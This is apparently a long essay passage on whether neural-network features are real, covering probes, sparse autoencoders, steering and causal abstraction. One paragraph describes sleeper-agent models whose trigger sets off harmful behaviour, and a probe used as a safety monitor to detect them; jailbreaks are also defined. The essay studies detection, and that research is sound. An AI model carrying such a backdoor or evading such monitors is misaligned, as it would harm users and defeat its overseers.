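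Others doubt that the network has a single, unified representation of the board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites 2024 work that found the network's world model to be fragmented, and warns that probes may make such a model look sounder than it is. A probe could recover the board correctly even if the network computed it using many separate rules of thumb, each covering a few squares.

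Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested for a world model without using probes. Different openings can lead to the same board, where the same moves are legal. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa's team found the network trained on expert games would predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal moves, most of the resulting games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have this problem.

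These findings are compatible with the interventions, most of which concern the network trained on random games. The non-linear probe was already less accurate on the expert-trained network, where it got 9.4 per cent of squares wrong, or about six per board, compared with about one per board for the other network. Expert players also reach only a narrow range of positions, so a network can predict their moves well without an internal board that works for every position.

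Even the better network gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues found that the total is very low early in the game but reaches 7 per cent by the fifty-eighth move. They also found that linear probes can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and attempts to play on a filled square from attempts to play out of turn. They have not yet tested whether the network uses these distinctions.

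Much of the dispute is about what "world model" means. The network trained on random games has one in the sense of activations that track the board and affect the predicted moves, but the evidence is against it having a single complete representation of the board that it always uses to predict moves. A realist can believe in the variables "mine", "yours" and "empty" without believing that the network has a world model in this second sense.

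### Probes for truth

Researchers can calculate the correct label for every square in an Othello game and generate as many games as they like. Probes for truth are harder to check. Researchers train these probes to separate true statements from false ones, hoping to detect when a language model's output conflicts with information inside the model.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels. It searches for a way to assign probabilities so that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, and one of the two is close to certain. Truth meets this condition, but agreement with popular opinion would meet it nearly as well, since people who accept a statement usually reject its negation.

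The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested this method in 2023, along with a probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on labelled statements. Both failed to generalise in basic ways. Probes trained on ordinary statements did badly on statements containing "not", whereas a probe that detected truth should have classified "Paris is not in Spain" as accurately as "Paris is in France".

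Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024, after finding two relevant directions in the activations of several language models. True statements lie further along the first direction than false ones, whether or not the statements are negated. Along the second, the order is reversed for negated statements. In a simplified version, let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. A statement's position is then t along the first direction and tp along the second. If all the training statements are ordinary, p is always 1, so the two positions are always equal and the probe may use their sum, t + tp. This sum is 2t for ordinary statements, so the probe classifies them all correctly, but it is zero for every negated statement, whether true or false.

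The same thing would happen in Othello if researchers recorded the board only on Black's turns. "Mine" and "black" would then always match, and more data of this kind would not show which one the network used. In both cases, researchers need examples in which the candidate variables differ, such as negated statements or White's turns.

A truth probe can also succeed because of the wording of its examples. Swapping names at random to make false statements may produce odd combinations of words, which a simple classifier could detect without any knowledge of the facts. Garg re-examined well-known claims that language models represent geography, the Othello board, truth, and the characteristics of users, comparing the probes with a baseline calculated from the input text alone. Some of the claims held up, but for others the text largely explained the probe results. High accuracy on several sets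 of statements therefore does not show that a model has a general representation of truth unless the probe clearly beats a classifier that uses only the words.

A probe can be a useful detector even when it is unclear what it detects. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt, sets off harmful behaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues took pairs of short exchanges in which a model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and used the average difference between the activations as a probe. The pairs included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Yet given a random triggered input and a random untriggered one, the probe scores the triggered one higher more than 99 per cent of the time. For an instrumentalist, that is nearly all a safety monitor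 needs to do. But the activations for triggered and untriggered inputs were so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them, so the probe's success does not show that the model represents danger along this direction.

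## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

In the Othello experiments, probing for "mine" instead of "black" changed the conclusion. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid that choice by learning a dictionary of candidate features from the activations alone. If the dictionary describes the network's own units, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should learn much the same dictionary.

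### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method relies on the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and only a few features are present in any one input. An activation x is then a sum

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …,

where the f's are the directions of the features and most of the a's are zero.

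A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. We can estimate how much of f₁ an activation contains by taking its dot product with f₁. If 20 other features are present with strength 1, they add an error of roughly √20 × 0.02 ≈ 0.09, which is tolerable. If 73,728 features were present at once, the error would be about 5.7 and would exceed the signal.

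Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders back to work in the 1990s by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who used sparse coding to explain how cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to images.

An autoencoder processes each activation as follows:

1. The encoder computes a score for every latent and sets negative scores to zero. The results are the strengths z₁, z₂ and so on.
2. The decoder gives each latent a direction d of length 1, and rebuilds the activation as x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … plus a constant.
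3. Training adjusts both parts to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …) as small as possible, on average over many activations.

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the rest is the sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researchers choose. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. The penalty also makes the strengths too small. For a single latent whose correct strength is a, the total (a − z)² + λz is smallest when z = a − λ/2.

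Newer designs avoid this by limiting how many latents are active. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k strongest latents for each activation and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and penalises the number of active latents.

### How the penalty can invent a unit

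Suppose a network has two perpendicular features of length 1 that always occur together. The activation is then f₁ + f₂, whose length is √2. An autoencoder with one latent for each feature needs two strengths of 1, so its penalty is 2λ. An autoencoder with one combined latent, pointing halfway between them, needs a single strength of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Both can reconstruct the activation perfectly, but training favours the combined latent because its penalty is lower.

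Sparse autoencoders can also learn combined latents for features that occur independently. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents can learn one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. An autoencoder with nine latents can learn one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one, and the sparsity penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ. Training a TopK autoencoder also favours combined latents, because a blue square then uses one of the k places instead of two.

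Someone inspecting the larger autoencoder would find a latent that is active only on blue squares. The latent would fit the data perfectly, although the network represents colour and shape separately. We cannot rule it out from the activations, because f₁ + f₂ is the same vector however we divide it up. The only basis for favouring one division is the researchers' preference for sparsity.

### Different random seeds

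Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights.

The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair them up before comparing them:

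1. An algorithm gave each latent in one autoencoder a different partner in the other, choosing the pairs that made the average cosine similarity as high as possible.
2. It did this once for the encoder's weights and once for the decoder's directions.
3. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

The two autoencoders shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia 160M, making nine in all. On average, about 35 per cent of the latents in one run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

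Chance does not explain the shared latents. Pythia's activations have 768 dimensions, so the closest of 32,768 random directions would usually have a similarity of only about 0.15. But the threshold of 0.7 is lenient, since it allows an angle of 46 degrees. A combined "blue square" latent has a similarity of 0.71 with "blue", so the decoder test could count the two as the same feature. Most pairs had similarities well above or well below the threshold, so its leniency probably affects few of them.

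Many of the unmatched latents had a clear meaning. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted which texts would activate it with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to activate on short groups of characters inside words. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but an autoencoder whose latents look sensible can still miss many features that another run finds.

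A realist could reply that both runs are right but incomplete. If a network had 100,000 features and each dictionary contained a random 32,768 of them, two accurate dictionaries would share only about 33 per cent of their latents. Larger dictionaries should then agree more, because each would cover more of the full set. But Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as the number of latents increased. This result counts against the reply, though not decisively, because larger dictionaries may contain more latents for rare features, and the rarest latents were the least likely to recur.

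Both autoencoders had the same network, data and design, so the 42 per cent of features that they share could be due to any of these. Their disagreement on the rest shows that features are not identifiable from low reconstruction error and sparsity alone. More than one dictionary can score well on both criteria, so a good score does not make a dictionary the right one.

### Larger dictionaries

Researchers also get different features when they change the size of the dictionary. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With a larger dictionary they found three base64 latents instead, for letters, for digits and for encoded text, an effect called feature splitting.

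Leask and colleagues wanted to know whether larger dictionaries only make finer distinctions. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, and inserted latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. The smaller autoencoder's reconstruction should improve if the inserted latent adds new information, and get worse if the smaller dictionary already covers that information, because it is then counted twice.

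Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, and adding such latents to the smaller autoencoder tended to improve it. For example, only the larger autoencoder had a latent for the phrase "make sure". When that latent was active, error rose from 2.2 to 2.5 in the larger autoencoder and from 2.7 to 3.3 in the smaller one.

Other latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To break such latents into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large one. The second autoencoder used about four of its latents for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with E. Given only descriptions of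 the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of similar size.

Splitting by itself is not much of a problem for a realist, since "animal" and "dog" can both be real categories. Combination is harder to accept, because a dictionary with a single unit for "blue square" and one that builds it from two units give rival accounts of how the network represents the same input, much as the liquid drop and shell models gave rival accounts of the nucleus.

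Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of autoencoder gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. The Einstein experiment does not prove that the smaller parts are the network's real units either. The second autoencoder, like the first, was trained to favour sparse descriptions, and it left 45 per cent of the variation in the directions unexplained.

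### Artificial data and random directions

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses artificial activations made from features chosen in advance. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. Each autoencoder had exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

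When all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs explained about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3, counting a feature as found if some latent had a similarity to it above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation. TopK then recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

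The superposition hypothesis was true in this test, since the activations were sparse sums of directions, but several designs still failed. TopK's near-perfect result may also depend on allowing the right number of latents per input, which nobody knows for a real network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 per cent when this number rose from 20 to 50.

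Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with versions whose training was restricted. One version kept its random decoder directions fixed during training, and another kept its random encoder weights fixed. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The table gives the share of variation that each version explained and a score for how well researchers could use its latents to edit one fact without disturbing others. The first column comes from JumpReLU autoencoders and the second from BatchTopK autoencoders.

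| Version | Variation explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also scored nearly as well as the trained one on interpretability. In this test, a language model describes each latent from the texts that activate it most, then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Its predictions were right 88 per cent of the time for the soft-frozen version and 90 per cent for the trained one. Another test used the single latent that best indicated a given concept, such as the topic of a news story. A frozen decoder and a trained one both scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

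The closest matches, however, come from the least random version. A soft-frozen direction can become 0.8r + 0.6f, where r is its starting direction and f is any perpendicular direction that training favours. Its similarity to f is 0.6, nearly thirty times what we would expect by chance. The versions with fully frozen parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so trained autoencoders learn something that random directions lack. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

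The experiment may also help explain why features differ between seeds. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that decoder directions tend to stay near their starting points, since small adjustments are enough to reduce the error. If so, two autoencoders with different seeds will end up with different latents even when both reconstruct the activations well.

### Untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomised the network being explained rather than the autoencoder. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. Such a network has learned nothing, so an autoencoder cannot find any learned computation in it.

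In many of the tests, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks on reconstruction and on how well a language model could describe them. In a control, the trained network received meaningless input, in which each word got a new random vector every time it appeared, and the description scores fell almost to chance.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself may supply the structure. If the vectors that represent words are already sparse sums of features, we can write them as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most of the entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a matrix of random weights W gives

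Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the strengths z are the same, so they are just as sparse. An autoencoder could recover them from the output of an untrained layer. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, and in small simulations random networks made their inputs look even sparser.

In trained networks, though, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests that they were more abstract. Latents in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, in every layer. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap between the scores of trained and random networks for the smallest models, and they cite work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. So an abstract latent in a late layer is better evidence of something the network learned than a latent for a single word, which may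 reflect only the text.

The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* raises the same problem for trained networks. Suppose developers train a model on text that includes nothing from Wikipedia, and researchers then train an autoencoder on the model's activations for Wikipedia articles. The autoencoder will probably find a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, because that makes the articles easier to reconstruct. But the model has never seen that style and cannot have learned a feature for it. The post proposes a test in which someone has to tell five real latents from five invented ones using only the model's weights and perhaps one prompt. If the network computes with the real latents, its weights should act differently on their directions than on other directions.

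### Autoencoders against probes

A dictionary may still be useful even if it does not describe the network's own units. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kantamneni's team trained one set of probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and another on the latents of an autoencoder for the same model. The latents gave no advantage, even when examples were scarce, some labels were wrong or one answer was much more common than the other. Another team, led by Zhengxuan Wu, tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B and found that ordinary probes detected them better than latents did, as did simply asking a language model.

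Latents cannot add information to the activations, but they could make the existing information easier to use. If the network had its own unit for happy sentiment and the dictionary contained it, a probe would need only one latent and could learn from a few examples. Latents gave probes no advantage when data were scarce, which is some evidence that the dictionaries often miss such units or that the tasks did not correspond to any.

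The apparent advantage of latents also depends on what they are compared with. Some earlier studies found that classifiers using latents did better than ordinary classifiers that used only the activation at the last word. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the advantage shrank when Kantamneni's team let the ordinary classifiers combine activations from the whole text. Results for controlling a model's output are no more encouraging. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used latents to suppress personal information, and only 1 of 36 interventions passed a strict comparison with random directions.

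After such results, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Peng and colleagues reply that the tests were the wrong kind, because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted, and there are many good ways to detect a known concept. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody has thought of, because it produces a list of candidates.

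Peng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rajiv Movva and others, who trained autoencoders on numerical representations of news headlines and speeches in the US Congress. Movva's team then looked for latents that predicted how many readers a headline attracted or which party a speaker belonged to. Peng and colleagues also cite work by Jack Lindsey and others on which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or completes a poem.

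These examples require different things of an autoencoder. Researchers can test a hypothesis about headlines against new headlines and their readership, so it does not matter whether any network uses the latent that suggested it. They may miss good hypotheses that another seed would have produced, but that does not make the ones they found false. An instrumentalist can accept this use without reservation. A claim about how a model completes a poem is a claim about the network, so it needs more evidence than a helpful list of candidates.

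### What agreement would be evidence of

Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders shared more of their latents when they were trained for longer, had fewer latents and allowed fewer to be active at once. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the activation strengths also agreed more than TopK ones did. Earlier studies with that penalty and smaller dictionaries had found that over 90 per cent of the latents for GPT-2 were shared.

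This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the lists are arbitrary, but runs can also agree because they share a bias. The penalty on strengths always favours one combined latent over two separate latents for features that occur together, so every run may learn the same combined latent even if the network has no such feature. The designs that agree best between seeds may not be the most accurate. TopK recovered the most features in the artificial test, although that test did not include the older designs, which agree best. In 2024 Luke Marks and colleagues improved TopK autoencoders by training two of them together and forcing them to match, so the match is no longer independent evidence of anything in the network.

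A shared seed can have a similar effect. Nikita Balagansky and colleagues used a public collection of autoencoders to match latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the Google DeepMind team that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed. Since latents may stay close to their starting weights, some of the matches were probably due to the shared seed and would not show that the layers share features.

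Agreement between different networks would be more impressive, because the weights of any one network could not explain it. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which says that as networks improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when trained on different kinds of data. Their main evidence was that better networks match more closely in which inputs have activations close together.

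Even perfect agreement of this kind would not identify the features, because the distances between representations do not determine how to divide the space into units. Two networks could place every coloured shape at the same distances from the others, and one autoencoder could still describe the shapes with six latents and another with nine. If autoencoders for two networks did find the same latents, researchers would still have to repeat the comparison with untrained networks, because the same text can produce similar latents in networks that have learned nothing.

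Two dictionaries with different latents can still identify the same region of a network's activation space. Suppose one has a "blue square" latent and the other has separate "blue" and "square" latents. The "blue square" latent lies in the plane that contains the other two, so both dictionaries can correctly show that the network uses that plane, even though they divide it differently. Bricken and colleagues found a pattern of this kind, in which latents for related topics formed similar clusters in dictionaries of different sizes. A realist has better evidence for such regions than for the latents within them, provided the clusters do not also appear when the network is untrained.

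## What changing a feature's activation shows

Two dictionaries can match in a region of activation space that has no effect on later layers. Researchers test whether part of an activation matters by changing it and observing the output. In the Othello network, for example, they changed the representation of an opponent's disc to that of the player's own. Such interventions resemble the experiments that convinced Hacking that electrons exist.

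### From electrons to representations

Hacking held that physicists who can use electrons to change other things, such as the charge on the niobium ball, have a reason to believe in electrons whichever theory of the electron is true. He summarized this as "if you can spray them, they are real." David Resnik and Psillos reject the conclusion because physicists must believe that electrons have certain properties, such as a negative charge, in order to use them, and their account of those properties comes from a theory. Matthias Egg defends a narrower version of entity realism, in which experiments justify belief in causal properties that instruments can detect, but not in properties that only a theoretical model attributes to the entity.

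In 2022 Bence Nanay extended Hacking's argument to mental representations. He discussed experiments on motor representations, the internal states that are supposed to guide movements such as reaching for a cup. Experimenters change the size or position of an object and measure how a person's grip or arm movement changes. Nanay concluded that we should believe in these representations while staying neutral about theories that explain the mind in terms of representations.

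In "Representations are (still) theoretical posits" (*Theoria*, 2025), Drayson counters that these experimenters manipulated the object, not the representation. They inferred a change in a representation because it best explained the change in the movement. Realists ordinarily make this kind of inference from a successful theory, and Nanay wanted to avoid it.

In another experiment, which Drayson takes from Thomson and Piccinini, researchers electrically stimulated neurons in monkeys that respond to motion in a particular direction, and the monkeys then moved their eyes in that direction more often. Drayson accepts that this may be a reason to believe in the neural property that the researchers changed. But someone who denies that the brain contains representations can also accept the result. Saying that the firing *represents* motion to the left requires a theory of what makes a neural state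 about something, which the argument from manipulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Drayson's objections are about brains. The first does not apply to neural networks, because researchers can set an activation to any value they like. The second does apply, because pushing an activation along some direction can show that the direction affects the output, but not that it represents coffee.

Inferring that something is real because researchers can "spray" it is harder to justify for network features than for electrons. Researchers can push an activation along any direction, even a random one, and a large enough push will usually change the output. If that made a direction a real feature, almost every direction would be one. The evidence has to come from whether the push causes the specific changes we would expect if the proposed feature were real.

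### How researchers change an activation

Researchers ablate a latent by subtracting its contribution. If the latent has direction d and strength z in an activation h, the new activation is h − zd. In steering, they add a chosen multiple of d, giving h + αd, where a negative α suppresses the feature.

Activation patching copies part of an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a language model should complete "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". If the second sentence begins with "Juana" instead, the answer should be "Kristi". Researchers run the model on both prompts, then rerun the first, replacing part of one layer's activation with the values from the second. If the answer switches to "Kristi", the copied part was enough to change the answer.

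Interventions on latents need some care, because an autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the directions of the latents, z the list of their strengths, b the autoencoder's constant and e the reconstruction error. Then

h = b + Dz + e.

Suppose researchers want to change the strengths from z to z′. If they replace h with b + Dz′, they make the intended change but also delete e. To keep the error, they should use

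h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

The deleted error can easily be larger than the intended change. An autoencoder that explains 85 per cent of the variation leaves 15 per cent in e, so the typical length of e is √0.15 ≈ 0.39 of the activation's typical distance from its average. If the edit moves the activation by a tenth of that distance, deleting e moves it about four times as far. The output might then change only because e is missing. Researchers can detect this with a null edit, in which z′ equals z. The activation should then stay the same, but it still changes if e has been deleted.

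Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that even the correct formula can produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes. They recommend comparing the edit with others of the same size, using replacement values that occur naturally, and measuring effects on unrelated behaviour. Keeping the error e can also make an ablation incomplete, because if the dictionary captured only part of a feature, the rest may be in e and still affect the output.

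### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A latent is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour. It is sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur. It is specific if changing it affects that behaviour and little else. Ablation tests necessity, and steering and patching test sufficiency, but a latent can pass or fail each test for the wrong reason.

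Suppose that a model refuses a request if either of two latents is active, and that both are active on dangerous requests. If only one were removed, the model would still refuse these requests, although it normally uses both. A test of necessity also needs a test of specificity, because removing a latent that the model needs for grammatical English would stop it from refusing politely, even though that latent is not specific to refusal.

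A successful test of sufficiency shows that some route leads from the latent to the behaviour, but not that the model normally takes it. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about refusal. If changing a layer's activations changes how often a model refuses, we can conclude that this intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that we have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

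### Steering in practice

In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to about 34 million latents on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responded to text about transport infrastructure. When asked for the best way to get to a nearby shop, the model suggested walking. When the researchers raised the latent to five times its highest normal strength, the model suggested walking across the bridge. The researchers took such results as evidence that their descriptions of the latents were correct.

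The same team also ablated latents while the model worked out the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. As expected, latents for Bryant, California and Los Angeles were active. But a latent's activation was a poor guide to how much ablating it affected the answer. So a description that fits the texts on which a latent is active may reveal little about what the latent does.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated this kind of experiment on an open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They used a public set of 32 autoencoders, one per layer, each with about 32,000 latents. A latent in layer 18 responded to words about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and steering it made the model write about coffee. Steering with a negative coefficient removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. So the basic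 result does not depend on Anthropic's model.

Other latents were less predictable. The table shows how some completions changed with the steering coefficient, which sets the strength of the intervention. A coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged.

| Description of latent | Prompt | Unsteered | Coefficient | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms | My favorite drink is | a margarita | 2 | coffee |
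| Effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | a margarita | 5 | coffee |
| | | | 6 or 8 | hot tea, with coffee mentioned later |
| Tennis and related terms | My favorite sport is | baseball | 1 | soccer |
| | | | 2 | tennis |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | An example for a bird is | hummingbird | 2, 5 or 10 | American robin |

The useful steering strength varied between latents. Some had an effect only at 10 or more, while the latent for coffee and health began to damage the model's grammar at 8. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and often did little in late ones.

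The latents' responses also depended on context. One latent, described as referring to drinks such as wine and coffee, responded to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" alone. Another, described as "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin", apparently because both words contain the token "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed this latent in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

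This last case counts against the latent's description but not against the latent itself. The latent responded to "coff", and suppressing it removed "coff", so what activates it matches what it does to the output. A realist could reject the label and still believe that a unit for that token exists. The pigeon latent is harder to defend, since its activation does not seem to match its effect on the output.

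Ronge and colleagues chose their examples rather than taking a representative sample, so the examples do not show how common such failures are. They also fixed the random seed, so each result is repeatable, but another seed might give a different word. Some of the odd results may have little to do with the latent. When several answers are almost equally likely, a small change to the activations in any direction may turn "baseball" into "soccer". Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this explanation.

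Lamsiyah and colleagues describe CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that tests whether steering can make a version of Llama 3.1 reply in a chosen language. Its score combines whether the reply is in the right language with how relevant it is. Steering with a simple direction, the difference between average activations, scored highest, at 84.5. The same method applied to the latents of an autoencoder scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

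The higher score is good evidence that directions in the activations can control the language of a reply without making the reply irrelevant. It supports realism about a language direction more strongly than the coffee examples support realism about their latents, because it does not rest on a few selected prompts. But it shows only that changing the activations along these directions is sufficient to change the language, and the model might normally choose its language in some other way.

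### Pathways that the model does not normally use

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how an intervention can succeed through a pathway that is normally inactive. As Lamsiyah and colleagues explain, the direction that researchers patch can combine a part that tracks the concept but has no effect on the output with a part that could affect the output but normally stays constant.

A small invented network shows how this works. Let x be 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular. One layer computes three numbers, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. The output is h₃ + 2h₂, and the network chooses a plural verb if it is positive and a singular verb if it is negative. The network therefore uses h₃, ignores h₁ and never activates h₂. Now suppose that researchers patch the direction that points equally along h₁ and h₂:

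1. A plural sentence has the activation (1, 0, 1) and the output 1. A singular one has the activation (−1, 0, −1) and the output −1.
2. To give the plural sentence the singular sentence's value along the patched direction, the researchers add (−1, −1, 0). The activation becomes (0, −1, 1).
3. The output is now 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, exactly as for a singular sentence.

The intervention switches the verb perfectly without changing h₃, the only number the network normally uses. Ablation is equally misleading. Removing the patched direction from the plural activation leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and removing it from the singular one leaves (−0.5, 0.5, −1). Both give an output of 0, so the network can no longer choose a verb. The direction therefore seems both sufficient and necessary for agreement, although the network does not use it.

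Researchers could discover the mistake by patching h₁ and h₂ separately, since neither change has any effect. They could also notice that h₂ is −1 after patching, although it is 0 for every real sentence. The value along the patched direction would look normal, because they copied it from a real sentence.

Makelov's team had criticised Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues' method for finding such directions, and Wu's team published a reply. Wu's team argued, among other things, that the explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once each side says what its explanations are for.

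This is a good reply for an instrumentalist who wants a way to control the verb, but it does not help someone who wants to know how the unmodified network chooses verbs. Predictions based on it may also fail outside the original experiment. In the invented network, anyone who thought agreement depended on the patched direction would expect damage to h₃ to be harmless, but it would ruin the network's verb agreement.

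The example also shows where Hacking's argument falls short for networks. The patched direction meets his standard, because researchers can use it to produce an effect elsewhere. That is enough for electrons, where the only question is whether they exist. But a realist about features also claims that the network uses them when nobody is intervening, and changing the output by intervening does not establish this.

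### Fitting an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a more ambitious approach that tests a whole algorithm instead of a single direction. Researchers propose a simple algorithm and look for parts of the network that behave like its intermediate variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for interpretability research and as part of an effort to avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to the model's internal workings.

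One standard task gives a network four objects, A, B, C and D. The network has to output "true" if the two pairs, A with B and C with D, are both equal or both unequal. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

1. Let L be true if A equals B.
2. Let R be true if C equals D.
3. Output "true" if L and R have the same value.

To test this algorithm, researchers take two inputs, for example one in which both pairs are equal and one in which A and B differ. They run the algorithm on the first input but use the value of L from the second, so its output changes from "true" to "false". They then make the corresponding swap in the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

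The network may not store L in a single neuron, so the researchers first have to decide where to make the swap. They train a reversible map that turns the activation into a new list of numbers, swap the numbers assigned to L, and turn the list back into an activation. This map is usually a rotation of the activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some restriction on the map, the test is trivial. Any algorithm for a task fits any network, given these assumptions:

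1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer gives a different activation for each input, so no information is lost.
3. Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The activation identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can compute L from it and store the answer wherever the researchers choose. After a swap, the new list of numbers may not correspond to any real input, so the map can turn it into any activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. In that case the map is carrying out the algorithm, and researchers learn nothing from the swap about how the network solves the task.

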